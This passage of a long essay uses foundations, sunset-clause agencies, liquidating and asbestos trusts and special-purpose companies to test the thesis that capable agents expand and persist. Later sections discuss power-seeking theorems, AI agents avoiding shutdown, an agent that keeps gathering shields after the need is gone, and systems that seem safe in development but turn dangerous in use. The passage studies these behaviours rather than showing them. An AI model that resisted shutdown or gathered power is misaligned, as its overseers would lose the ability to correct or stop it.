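Boin and colleagues suggest several ways in which an organization might survive past the expiry date in its sunset clause. It may persuade its political patrons that they need it. Its critics may leave it alone because they expect it to disappear anyway. Employees may work harder to prove that it is indispensable, or find a new purpose for it before the date arrives. The founders may also have included the clause mainly to reassure opponents. These explanations are speculative, but they all concern the period before expiry, when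 an agency still has money, staff and time to argue for its survival.

The US government set up the Federal Energy Administration in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo, expecting it to regulate oil and gas and promote conservation for a couple of years. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes how the agency's aim changed from managing the embargo to achieving energy independence, so that no future embargo could hurt the country. The new aim had no clear end point, because another embargo was always possible. In 1977 Congress moved the agency's functions into a new Department of Energy, which still exists. Nearly 20 years later, when Republicans wanted to abolish that department, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that the overwhelming majority of its programmes would continue even if they succeeded.

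The Resolution Trust Corporation kept to its original task. Congress created it in 1989 to take over failed savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, and sell their assets. The law required it to close by the end of 1996. Congress later brought the date forward by a year, and the corporation closed on 31 December 1995 after handling 747 failed institutions. By then most of the work was finished, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a permanent agency, took over a shrinking stock of assets. The Resolution Trust Corporation also had less opportunity than the energy agency to redefine its purpose, because few lenders were failing once the crisis had passed and it could not easily claim that selling their assets was a permanent need.

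President Donald Trump established the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, with an expiry date for only one of its parts. The order renamed an existing office, the United States Digital Service, as the United States DOGE Service and gave it no end date, so it can continue until a president or Congress abolishes it. Within that office, the order created a temporary organization to pursue the president's agenda until 4 July 2026. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized entity. By then, several of its former staff had taken other government posts. If Kupor was right, the expiry date can't explain why DOGE faded, since it was still eight months away.

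## Trusts and companies confined by law to one task

A legislature can always renew an agency that it has given a sunset clause. Private founders can set limits that are harder to undo, because they can give outsiders the right to enforce them in court. If the managers of a limited-purpose entity, a trust or company with only one permitted task, try to do more, an outsider can sue them.

The trust is the oldest of these forms. Its founder transfers property to trustees, who become the legal owners but must use it for the purpose stated in the trust document. The US tax regulation *§ 301.7701-4 Trusts* (eCFR) describes the usual purpose as protecting or conserving property for beneficiaries, who typically only accept the benefits. If the trustees keep the money or spend it on another project, the beneficiaries can sue, and a court can remove the trustees or make them repay it. Charitable trusts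 often have no particular beneficiaries, so a public official, usually the state's attorney general, can sue instead. A trust can restrain even ambitious trustees, as long as somebody has a reason to watch them and the right to sue.

### The rule against perpetuities

The law also used to limit how long a private trust could last, whatever its founder wanted. For more than two centuries, the rule against perpetuities was the main limit on a donor's power to tie up property for later generations, according to *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003). Under the rule, each beneficiary's right to the property had to become certain, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. If the youngest such person named in the document lived another 70 years, the limit was 91 years. In practice, the rule held family trusts to about 90 years,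 according to an article by the law professor Ray Madoff, summarized in ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*. Charitable trusts could last forever, so the rule did not prevent permanent foundations.

Many American states have since relaxed or abolished the rule. Dukeminier and Krier counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had done so for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts, and in *Perpetuities or Tax* (2005), Schanzenbach and Sitkoff counted 21 states. The main cause was a federal tax that Congress introduced in 1986 on wealth passing to grandchildren and later generations. Each donor had an exemption, which eventually reached $3.5 million. Exempt money could stay in a trust and benefit successive generations without incurring the tax, so a longer trust saved more tax.

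Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found in *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (2006) that states that abolished the rule before this tax existed attracted no extra trust business. Their earlier paper, *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), found that states that abolished it afterwards had gained roughly $100 billion in trust assets by 2003. Most donors apparently had little interest in perpetual trusts until those trusts could save their descendants tax.

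The states gained little directly, since none charged a fee for creating a trust and several did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. But banks manage trusts for a fee, and ABA Journal reports that banking lobbyists encouraged the repeals. Niskanen similarly expected much of the demand for keeping a bureau alive to come from its suppliers.

Removing the rule against perpetuities may not be valid in every state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are perpetual trusts unconstitutional (in five states)?* describes a 2014 article on the question by Steven Horowitz and Robert Sitkoff. Some of these states' constitutions call perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a free state" and forbid them. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, compares perpetual trusts with the fee tail, an old form of ownership that kept land within a family line. Landowners escaped the fee tail through a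 court procedure that converted it into ordinary ownership, whereas legislators in the American states removed the rule against perpetuities themselves.

### Liquidating trusts

When a bankrupt company closes, some of its property may take years to sell, and it may have claims worth pursuing in court. A liquidating trust takes over these assets, turns them into cash and distributes the proceeds, mostly to creditors. For tax purposes, the beneficiaries count as the owners of the assets, so the trust is not taxed as a separate business. The tax regulation allows this treatment only if everything the trust does is reasonably necessary to liquidate the assets and distribute the proceeds. The trust loses this treatment if the trustee prolongs the liquidation unreasonably or if business activities obscure the trust's purpose.

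The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will confirm this status in advance if the trust meets certain conditions. In two recent rulings, the trusts had to distribute their net income and sale proceeds at least once a year, apart from reasonable reserves. They could hold spare cash only in bank deposits, Treasury bills and similar assets. These rules would leave a trustee very little money to build a lasting business.

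The time limits are looser. The trust document must normally set an end date no more than five years away. A bankruptcy court can extend that date for a fixed period if it finds that the liquidation needs more time, but it must approve each extension separately. In both rulings, the trust documents also capped extensions at three years in total unless the IRS agreed that a longer extension would not affect the trust's tax status.

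In practice, trustees can obtain many extensions. In a ruling released in January, the IRS (2026) considered a trust that the court had already extended five times. The trustee wanted a sixth extension because lawsuits were still unresolved, and planned to keep asking for more until they ended. The IRS agreed. In July the IRS (2026) released a similar ruling for a trust with two earlier extensions, and another IRS ruling concerns a trust with three. These cases are a biased sample, since a trust that finishes on time has no reason to ask for a ruling.

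The Woodbridge Liquidation Trust began in February 2019 under a bankruptcy plan, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, which reproduces the trust's disclosures. TradingView's *Woodbridge Liquidation Trust Executes Amendment to Trust Agreement*, an automated summary that may contain errors, reports that the trust's supervisory board approved changes in October 2025 to let it continue past 15 February 2027, eight years after it began. In June 2026 the trust still held about $56.7 million, according to Equibles. Another such trust, the Tribune Litigation Trust, did end. Kroll's *Tribune Trust Litigation* lists its distribution of settlement money in December 2021 and a notice of its dissolution in March 2022.

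A trustee who is paid for as long as the trust lasts has a reason to delay closing it. Creditors can object in court, but they may prefer to wait if a lawsuit could still bring in money. When the trustee of the RDC Liquidating Trust asked for two more years, nobody filed an objection, according to ElevenFlo's *RDC Liquidating Trust extended through March 2028*. The creditors may have agreed with the trustee, or each may have had too little at stake to pay a lawyer.

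Under a similar rule in the tax regulation, trusts that clean up polluted sites lose their status if business or investment activities obscure that purpose. People can sometimes also enforce a trust's limits even if it owes them no money. A trust for environmental projects in the Penobscot estuary in Maine must report to a federal court under the settlement of a lawsuit by two campaign groups, the Maine People's Alliance and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Its trustee did so in Greenfield Penobscot Estuary Project Trust's *Quarterly Progress Report for the Third Quarter of 2025* (2025).

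### The Manville trust and its fixed fund

Asbestos can cause disease decades after people are exposed to it, so a bankrupt manufacturer may owe money to people who are not yet ill. Section 524(g) of the US bankruptcy code lets the company transfer these liabilities, along with some of its assets, to a trust that compensates present and future claimants. In *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office counted 60 asbestos trusts created since 1988, with about $37 billion in total.

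A trust with a fixed fund may not have enough to pay everyone in full. It therefore gives each claim a value, based mainly on the disease, and pays every claimant the same percentage of that value. In simplified form,

payment percentage = money available for claims ÷ value of present and expected future claims

The money available includes expected investment returns and excludes running costs. If the trustees set the percentage too high, people who fall ill later will get less or nothing, and if they set it too low, some claimants will die without receiving money the trust could have afforded to pay them.

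The trustees have to revise the payment percentage as forecasts change. In July 2013 the trustees of the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust cut it from 9.4% to 6.5%, according to the trust's *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2013), so a $100,000 claim would have paid $6,500 instead of $9,400. They raised it to 7.7% in October 2015, according to another notice from the trust. Both times they consulted an advisory committee and a legal representative. In trusts of this kind, the committee usually speaks for current claimants and the representative for future ones, so the committee has a reason to oppose a percentage that is too low and the representative one that is too high.

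Manville, once the largest American producer of asbestos, was the first company to use a bankruptcy reorganization to create a fund for mass injury claims, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The trust began work in 1988 and was expected to be able to pay every claim in full. Its chief financial officer told the US Senate that the bankruptcy plan had predicted 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life, but more than 100,000 arrived within the first 12 months (Lederer, 2005, *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*).

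Lederer put the trust's original funding at about $2.2 billion. Ignoring investment returns and running costs, that comes to $22,000 each for 100,000 claims, but less than $3,200 each for the more than 690,000 claims the trust had received by September 2005.

In July 1990 the trust ran out of cash, and a federal judge, Jack Weinstein, halted nearly all payments. The company agreed that November to pay up to $520 million more over seven years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manville Trust for Asbestos Victims to Get Cash Infusion* (1990). Until 1995 the trust paid only people in urgent medical or financial need. A settlement then set payments at 10% of each claim's value. The managing trustee had said in 1994 that he hoped to raise the percentage when he knew more about future claims, but in June 2001 the trust cut it to 5% because too many new claims had arrived.

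Under the 1995 rules, a claim for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, was worth $200,000, and the trust paid 10% of that, or $20,000. New rules in 2002 raised the claim's value to $350,000, but the trust paid only 5%, or $17,500. By August 2002 the trust had paid over $2.9 billion to about 500,000 claimants, an average of roughly $5,800 each, according to Austern (2002).

Lederer's testimony includes the following forecasts. Those from 1993 onwards cover only claims still to come.

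| Year of forecast | Number of claims expected |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 45,000 |
| 1986 | 83,000 to 100,000 |
| 1993 | about 302,000 or 317,000 (two forecasts) |
| 1995 | 511,000 |
| 1997 | 550,000 |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 (range 748,000 to 2,685,000) |
| 2005 | about 900,000 (range 600,000 to 1,500,000) |

Alexander Walker, who made the first of these forecasts, warned that the total could exceed 600,000 if large numbers of people with only minimal changes on their X-rays filed claims. The planners should have taken this warning more seriously. By 2005 the trust had received 573,000 claims for conditions other than cancer. Forecasts of cancer claims were more reliable, because the amount of exposure largely determines how many people develop cancer. Other claims depend more on lawyers, screening programmes and the trust's own rules.

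Atlantic fixed its closing date and adjusted its annual grants, but the Manville trustees can't choose when claims will stop, so they adjust the share of each claim that they pay. The 2005 forecast extended to 2054, 66 years after the trust began. Confining an organization to one task can therefore require it to last a long time. If the trustees spent the fund early in order to close, they would fail future claimants.

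The trust has also expanded in one respect, by forming a wholly owned subsidiary in December 1998 that processes claims for it and for other asbestos trusts. This may well lower costs for everyone, but people employed to handle Manville claims now have work that could continue after those claims end. The trust also controlled Manville itself for a time, with 80% of the shares by the end of 1992. It held them to raise money for claimants, so controlling a large manufacturer did not change its purpose.

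The limit on the trust's purpose has held because several groups can go to court to defend their share of the money. Smith's *Resolving Asbestos Claims* lists victims' groups, claimants' lawyers, the company and several courts among those who shaped the trust, often with conflicting aims. The trustees could make their own work easier by overpaying current claimants, since people who are not yet ill can't complain. A representative for future claimants makes this harder, but an honest forecasting error can also leave too little money for them, as the early shortfall showed. The trust should end when it has paid the last valid claim, ideally with little money left.

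### Special-purpose companies

In a securitization, a trust buys a group of loans, and investors buy rights to the borrowers' payments. The tax regulation gives the example of a bank that holds a portfolio of mortgages as trustee but has no power under the trust document to reinvest the repayments. Such a trust shrinks as borrowers repay their loans and the money passes to investors, even if the trustee would prefer to manage a growing fund.

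The borrowers may also be limited-purpose entities. A property group often puts each shopping centre into a separate special-purpose company, which borrows against that building alone. The lender then has less reason to worry about the rest of the group. *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (Gropper, 2009), a New York bankruptcy court's opinion, describes the usual restrictions. The company can take on little debt beyond its mortgage and ordinary running costs. It cannot liquidate or combine with other companies, and its documents restrict mergers, asset sales and changes to the documents themselves.

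Many such companies must also have independent directors (or managers, in some types of company) with no other ties to the group. The company can't file for bankruptcy without their consent. Lenders call this arrangement "bankruptcy remote" because it is meant to make a filing unlikely.

The lender enforces the restrictions, usually by treating a violation as a default and demanding repayment. The company's staff, if it has any, rarely have much to gain by breaking them. Its parent has more to gain, since it could use the company's income or property to help the rest of the group. Once the company repays the loan, the lender normally has no reason to enforce the restrictions.

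### The General Growth bankruptcy

General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 American shopping centres, many of them through special-purpose companies. Its mortgages typically lasted three to seven years, with most of the principal due at the end, so it relied on new loans to repay old ones. When credit markets collapsed in 2008, it could no longer do this. Its properties were still performing well, and their operating income rose by 4.5% that year, but about $18.4 billion of the group's debt was due by the end of 2012. In April 2009, 388 companies in the group, including the parent, filed for bankruptcy protection. The group left out 14 others because none of its reasons for filing applied to them.

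Several lenders asked the court to dismiss the bankruptcy cases of about 20 subsidiaries, arguing that the companies were solvent and had no mortgages due before March 2010. Some of the subsidiaries could file for bankruptcy only with the written consent of every manager, including two independent managers. Their documents also required the independent managers to consider only the interests of the company, including its creditors, as far as the law allowed. One lender's representative testified that he had thought the independent manager's role was to prevent a bankruptcy filing.

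Corporation Service Company, a firm that provides professional directors, had supplied independent managers to the boards of more than 150 General Growth subsidiaries. Before the bankruptcy filings, General Growth removed them from some of these boards and appointed two more experienced people, Charles Cremens and John Howard. The original managers learned of this only after the filings. The letter notifying their firm was dated 16 April, the day most of the companies filed, but gave 4 March as the effective date. General Growth's president said the company had wanted people who understood restructuring and had enough time for it. He added that an announcement might have revealed the group's plans and that no contract required one.

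Gropper called the removals "admittedly surreptitious" but refused to dismiss the cases. The companies' documents did not stop their owner from replacing the independent managers, and the new managers met the formal requirements. He also held that managers of a solvent company governed by Delaware corporate law owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they could consider the interests of the whole group when deciding whether to file for bankruptcy. Lenders were mistaken if they thought an independent manager could sit on a board solely to vote against bankruptcy.

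The obvious weakness was that the parent could replace the managers whose consent it needed. The lenders could have required notice of any replacement, or a right to approve it, but their documents included neither. Yet the replacements may not have changed the outcome, because the original managers remained on some of the other boards and voted for bankruptcy there too. Even a manager whom the parent could not remove would have owed a duty to the shareholders, which favoured the parent through the chain of ownership. A lawyer for General Growth said that "the assumption by the lenders was that the independent director was not really independent." The lenders had expected the managers to favour them, but the managers legally owed loyalty to the company and its owners. Law Journal Newsletters (2009) concluded that creditors should not count on an independent director to refuse a filing when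 the parent also files.

The lenders' other protections held up better. Although several lenders objected, the court let the parent use the subsidiaries' surplus cash, but it required the group to keep paying the lenders interest and maintaining the properties. It also gave the lenders new claims on the transferred cash. Gropper stressed that his decision did not allow anyone to combine the subsidiaries' assets and debts with those of the rest of the group, and each mortgage remained secured on its own property.

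One lender argued that a subsidiary called the Lancaster Trust had no right to file, because US bankruptcy law lets a trust file under these provisions only if it carries on a business. Gropper disagreed, since the trust owned and operated a shopping centre for profit. An appeals court had earlier found that a trust that existed only to secure the repayment of loans to Eastern Air Lines was not a business trust, but Gropper distinguished the Lancaster Trust from it. A parent that wanted a trust like the Eastern one to file could not make it eligible by replacing its trustee.

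## Which features produced the limit, and what the cases prove

General Growth's lenders thought they had a veto over bankruptcy, but the parent company could replace the managers who held it. Atlantic's trustees had even more freedom, since they could have dropped their closing date at any board meeting, but they closed the foundation anyway. So whether a limit holds doesn't depend only on whether someone has the power to remove it. It also depends on who would gain from removing it, whether outsiders can tell when the end has come, and what happens if nobody does anything.

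| Case | Can outsiders see the end condition? | Who can change it? | Who gains if the limit fails? | What happens if nobody acts? | Who enforces it? | What survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Philanthropies | Yes, a date | Its trustees | Staff and grantees | Grants continue, and the money may or may not run out | Nobody outside | Fellowships, two new organizations, grantees' projects |
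| Gates Foundation | Yes, a date | Gates and the board | Staff and grantees | The date arrives, perhaps with money left | Mainly Gates, while he lives | Still open |
| Freedom to Marry | Yes, a court ruling | Its leaders | Staff | It stays open | Nobody in law, though donors could object | Allied groups, an archive, a new campaign |
| Texas agencies | Yes, a date in law | The Legislature | Staff and some regulated businesses | The agency expires | The Legislature, by not renewing | Often the agency's functions |
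| Resolution Trust Corporation | Yes, a date in law | Congress | Staff | It expires | Congress, by not extending it | Leftover assets at another agency |
| Manville trust | Only once claims stop | Nobody, in practice | People paid to handle claims | It keeps paying claims | Claimants' representatives and courts | Still open |
| General Growth's property companies | Yes, repayment of the loan | Lender and parent together | The parent | The restrictions continue until repayment | The lender | The companies and their separate mortgages |

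Outsiders can tell when the end condition has arrived in every case except the Manville trust, which may be paying claims until the middle of the century. But a visible end is not enough to make an organization close. Everyone could see that vaccines had beaten polio, but the March of Dimes turned to birth defects instead of closing.

Outside enforcement and automatic expiry are less common, and neither is necessary. Freedom to Marry had neither and closed as completely as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which had both. These features matter most when the people inside an organization want to continue, as at the limited-life foundation whose trustees looked for a legal way around their donor's closing clause and found none.

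### Goals, money, people and law

A narrow goal may make closure more likely among ordinary organizations as well as celebrated ones. Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, studied eight small, young mental-health nonprofits in New York State. Four appeared closed in official records, but after interviewing their leaders, she concluded that only one had ended completely. Another was a "zombie" that had stopped pursuing its mission without formally disbanding, a third had disbanded and re-formed with mostly the same people, and the fourth was still operating.

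Two of the struggling or closed organizations had aimed at one particular law or regulation, and they disappeared or re-formed once the legislation failed or changed. Searing concluded that such nonprofits are likely to close but also tend to come back in another form or widen their scope if circumstances allow. Two cases can't establish a tendency, but they resemble Freedom to Marry and the campaign that some of its staff later joined.

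An organization can also escape a narrow goal by rewriting it, as the Federal Energy Administration did after the oil embargo, but this may be a poor way to survive. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, followed 142 independent US federal agencies from the 1930s to 2011. Agencies that changed their missions before relevant legislation, or in the same year, were more likely to end than those that didn't. Only agencies that changed their missions after it were less likely to end.

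Money differs from a goal or a date because spending it makes a reversal harder every year. In 2003 Atlantic could still have become a permanent foundation of its existing size by cutting its grants. By 2012 it had spent or promised most of the money. A date in a charter doesn't become harder to change as it approaches. Gates and his board could probably postpone the 2045 closure as easily in 2044 as today, unless the foundation has spent most of its money by then. A shortage of money doesn't always shorten an organization's life, though. The Manville trustees responded to one by paying each claimant less.

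Concern for employees could ease closure or discourage it. Atlantic and Freedom to Marry paid their staff to accept closure, whereas Soros kept his foundations open partly for his employees' sake. Founders' authority helped Feeney and Wolfson close their organizations, but Garrison lost the vote when he tried to dissolve the American Anti-Slavery Society. Of the eight nonprofits Searing studied, the only one that had clearly closed had the largest paid staff. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Niskanen's account, although severe internal conflict had also damaged the organization.

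A sunset law can make closure the default, but the legislators who apply it have their own interests. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause in a single statute from a general sunset law, such as the one in Texas. A general law gives legislators a threat they can use repeatedly. The Mercatus Center describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that helps a legislature limit the executive's influence over agencies. Legislators can't bargain with an agency they have abolished, so they have some reason to threaten closure more often than they carry it out.

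Renewing a law might even strengthen the measures its sunset clause was supposed to limit. According to Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics*, the law professor Emily Berman argued in 2013 that sunset clauses in federal counterterrorism laws help entrench excessive security measures.

### The argument from counterexamples

The case against convergent expansion that people build on these organizations runs roughly as follows:

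1. If convergent expansion is true, agents with almost any goal will gather resources and try to persist.
2. These organizations had goals and the power to pursue them.
3. They did not expand or persist.
4. So convergent expansion is false.

In Premise 1, what would be useful to an agent is taken as a guide to what it will do. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this step, which he finds in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he points out, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may decline something useful because getting it would damage something else it values.

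Atlantic's trustees did much the same. More years would have been useful for their health programmes, but they also cared about who would control the money in those years. Their decision to close counts against inferring that an agent will pursue survival because survival is useful, but not against the claim that survival is useful.

Thorstad adds that the usual argument for existential risk needs the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A charity that closes can't refute this claim, because nobody expected the charity to seek that much power if it stayed open.

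Premise 2 is true in a modest sense. These organizations had money and staff, but none had the overwhelming technology and lack of rivals that Bostrom assumed when he predicted unlimited acquisition. Their cases are evidence about agents that face competitors, courts and employee fatigue.

Premise 3 is half wrong. Freedom to Marry and Atlantic both expanded for years and then stopped. The argument still shows that some capable organizations could have continued and chose not to, so an agent will not necessarily pursue survival even when survival would be useful to it.

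### Objections

A defender of the thesis can answer that these founders wanted their organizations to end, so closing was a success. Freedom to Marry and the Resolution Trust Corporation fit this answer because each had a task that could be finished. If the thesis covers only open-ended goals, it does not apply to what either organization would do after finishing its task.

Atlantic fits the description badly, because its causes had no end and its trustees valued the closing date partly as a means to other things. Anyone defending the thesis also has to identify an organization's goal from evidence that predates its closure, because inferring the goal from the closure itself makes the thesis impossible to refute.

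Restricting the thesis in this way also has a drawback. Freedom to Marry shut down after reaching its bounded goal, but Bostrom's hypothetical maker of 32 paperclips never stopped, even though its goal was also bounded. Admittedly, the paperclip maker had nothing better to do, while Freedom to Marry's employees had other campaigns to join and its donors had other uses for their money.

Selection is a more serious problem, since historians and journalists write about closures like Atlantic's because they are remarkable. Roughly nine in ten American foundations have no planned end, and nobody has counted how many campaigns close after winning. Searing describes an earlier study by Hager, who tested eight explanations for the demise of 37 nonprofits around Minneapolis. He found strong support for the explanation that they were small and new, and only some support for the explanation that they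 had completed their mission.

Selection bias most weakens conclusions about which features cause closure. We learn little from finding that most organizations that closed had visible end conditions unless we also know how many organizations had them and carried on.

An organization's survival is also weak evidence of what its leaders would choose if they considered closing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that many charities don't consider closure even when they plan for different scenarios. It describes one charity, Full Frame, that closed with money left and whose website will stay online for at least eight more years, with more free material than before. If most charities never discuss closing, they may continue more out of habit than from a wish to survive.

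Several of the organizations also behaved as the thesis predicts until late in their lives. Atlantic temporarily cut its grants to protect its planned lifespan. This supports the claim that agents gather resources and protect themselves while they have work to do. The cases count only against the claim that agents will keep doing so indefinitely. That is still worrying, because an organization that will eventually stop can do a great deal of harm while it is growing.

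Niskanen's followers could object that the members of these organizations lost very little when they closed, since they had severance pay or other jobs. This is a good objection if the question is whether employees' interests keep organizations alive, because the cases hardly test that. The objection is weaker when applied to the philosophers' version, in which the reason to survive comes from the organization's goal. That reason would have been just as strong at Atlantic if every employee had been delighted to leave.

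Courts and legislatures backed many of the limits, so these organizations may merely have been contained. This is largely true of the Manville trust and General Growth's subsidiaries. Such cases fit Grace's observation that people have kept corporations under control, but they show little about what an unsupervised organization would want.

The objection doesn't apply to Atlantic or Freedom to Marry, which nobody could have forced to close. But both operated in a legal system that protected their grants and let other organizations take over their causes. A founder who expected the money to be stolen or the victory to be ignored would have had a much better reason to keep the organization open.

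### Three versions of the thesis

How much these cases matter depends on the strength of the claim. Three versions are common, often in the same discussion:

- Every capable agent expands and persists for as long as it can.
- Most capable agents do.
- Capable agents with open-ended goals do.

Atlantic and Freedom to Marry refute the claim that every agent with goals tries to survive. This is a modest result, because few careful writers have defended that claim, but people do sometimes treat it as a law.

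The cases don't refute the claim about most agents, mainly because the evidence is so hard to interpret. Foundations usually persist, but they are permanent by default. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies of government bodies and found that on average more than half of the organizations ended during the period under study. But those that politicians abolished, like Lewis's agencies, may have wanted very much to continue.

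Atlantic and less well-documented foundations like it are the only real evidence against the claim that an agent with open-ended goals has reason to persist. Atlantic's trustees chose to close it partly to protect its goals, so the claim should be narrowed to agents that expect to keep their goals. This condition makes the claim less useful for predicting what organizations do.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

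Some researchers have tried to establish the claim about most agents mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021, and Thorstad sets out a simplified version. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. At the start it can enter one of two rooms, where it can move around, or shut down and stay in that single state forever. The power of a state s is

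Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted so that only future rewards count. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

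The theorem then compares goals by reshuffling which outcomes get which rewards. Suppose the agent can end up in shutdown, room A or room B, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on and going to its preferred room. If a running agent could choose among ten final states instead of two, shutdown would get the highest reward in one assignment in eleven. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the futures open after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many reshufflings favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

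The counting is correct, but to predict what an agent will do from it, we have to assume that the agent could about as easily have ended up with any of the reshuffled goals as with the one it has. Thorstad rejects this assumption. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces another valid reward function, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more wicked reshufflings, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be wicked.

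Organizations illustrate his point well. Of all the ways a foundation could spend the next century, only a tiny fraction involve closing within 20 years. Donors don't choose among them at random, though, and roughly one in ten decides that the foundation will end. The theorem is consistent with this because it concerns how many goals are possible, not which ones founders prefer.

The model also assumes that the agent's reward function never changes, so any option it keeps open can later serve its own purposes. But Atlantic's trustees thought that the options they kept open would pass to people with different purposes. Keeping options open is worth much less to an agent in that position.

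Thorstad has two further objections to the use of the theorem. First, avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Second, he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland, so the danger would have an easy fix. If we reply that a clever agent would treat all those states as much the same, we stop relying on the number of states, which is what made shutdown look unattractive.

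An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), criticizes the models more broadly. The models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but represent the agents' thinking with simple forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They also leave out moral understanding and assume almost nothing about the agents' designers, who matter for AI much as founders matter for foundations.

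Thorstad's criticism seems right, but it removes an argument for expecting power-seeking without providing an equally good one for expecting restraint. He relies partly on the moral understanding of language models, citing GPT-4o's refusal, in a hypothetical scenario, to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. A system's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of how it would act with real power. Bales and colleagues describe how a system could appear safe during development and become dangerous once in use.

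In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to places without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though this now wasted effort. A founder can write an end condition into a charter that people will read and argue about, but people who train an AI system can reward the behaviour they want and still get a system that gathers something useful long after the need for it has gone.

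Critics of instrumental convergence sometimes make the random-goals assumption themselves. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow, who found that only a few goals are convergent if we assume little about an agent's designers: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results treat an AI system's desires as a random sample of all possible desires. Real systems' goals may be far from random, and the difference could make those systems either more dangerous or safer.

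### The missing comparison

The best evidence on end conditions would come from following similar organizations from their creation, some with an end condition and some without. Nobody appears to have done this for foundations or campaigns. The closest study, by van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, covers government agencies. They counted an agency as having a sunset clause if its first entry in the official government manual mentioned a cutoff date, a specific goal or a fixed budget for its whole life. Using the first entry meant that they captured limits present from the start.

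After allowing for size, legal origin and other characteristics, agencies with such a limit were about 2.6 to 3.6 times as likely to end in a given year as those without one, depending on the statistical model. That is close to Lewis's estimate for temporary agencies and within the wide margin of error in the study of New Deal organizations.

The result has several weaknesses as a test of self-limitation. Legislators presumably give end conditions to agencies whose work they expect to finish soon, so those agencies might have closed early anyway. The researchers combined dates, goals and budgets into one category, so the result doesn't show whether one works better than the others. They also counted an agency as terminated when it merged with or became part of another, and many such endings would fail the successor test. Finally, an agency's surroundings had a large effect. Once there were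 more than 66 independent agencies, each additional one raised the risk of termination for all of them, probably because they were competing for the same money and political attention.

Other studies add limited evidence. Only three of the twelve that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed tested the effect of a sunset clause. Two found that it shortened an organization's life, though both seem to come from Lewis's work on federal agencies, and the third found no effect. Definitions of an ending also vary across the studies. Some include a change of name, while others require the organization to disappear or merge. Annual termination rates range from 0.4% to 3.1%, and an unknown part of that difference reflects the organizations and countries studied.

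Research on whole states doesn't show whether a particular agency accepted its end or fought it. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* summarizes a comparison by a team that interprets sunset provisions as a one-time shift of resources away from low-value agencies and rules, not a permanent boost to growth. The results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive, and even clear results would only describe a state's economy.

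The United States has no definitive register of nonprofits that have closed, and Searing had to interview people to learn that one of her four supposedly closed organizations was still operating. Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz (2005) noted that most studies of closure look for characteristics associated with failure, and that few examine how closure happens.

A useful study could start with foundations that were created in the same years, have similar endowments and causes, and whose founders are still alive. Researchers would record each end condition before anyone knew whether the foundation would honour it. They would then track staff numbers, spending, changes of purpose and attempts to amend the charter, and follow the money and people after each closure. Donors who choose an end date would still differ from those who don't, perhaps in how much they trust their successors. The most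 informative cases would be those where the founder has died, the money has lasted longer than expected, and the trustees would like to continue.

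## AI systems whose goals allow them to stop

AI systems allow a comparison that is missing for foundations and campaigns. Researchers can train two agents the same way, except that only one has a reason to accept its end, and observe what each does. So far they have tried this only with small systems.

An agent's end condition can be part of its own goals, as Freedom to Marry's was, or people can impose it from outside. Designers can build it into the goals by giving the agent a task it can finish, making shutdown its only goal, or training it to have no preference about how long it runs.

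### Tasks that an agent can finish

Simple arithmetic shows why Bostrom's paperclip-making agent never reaches a stopping point, even though its finite task of making 32 paperclips seems to provide one.

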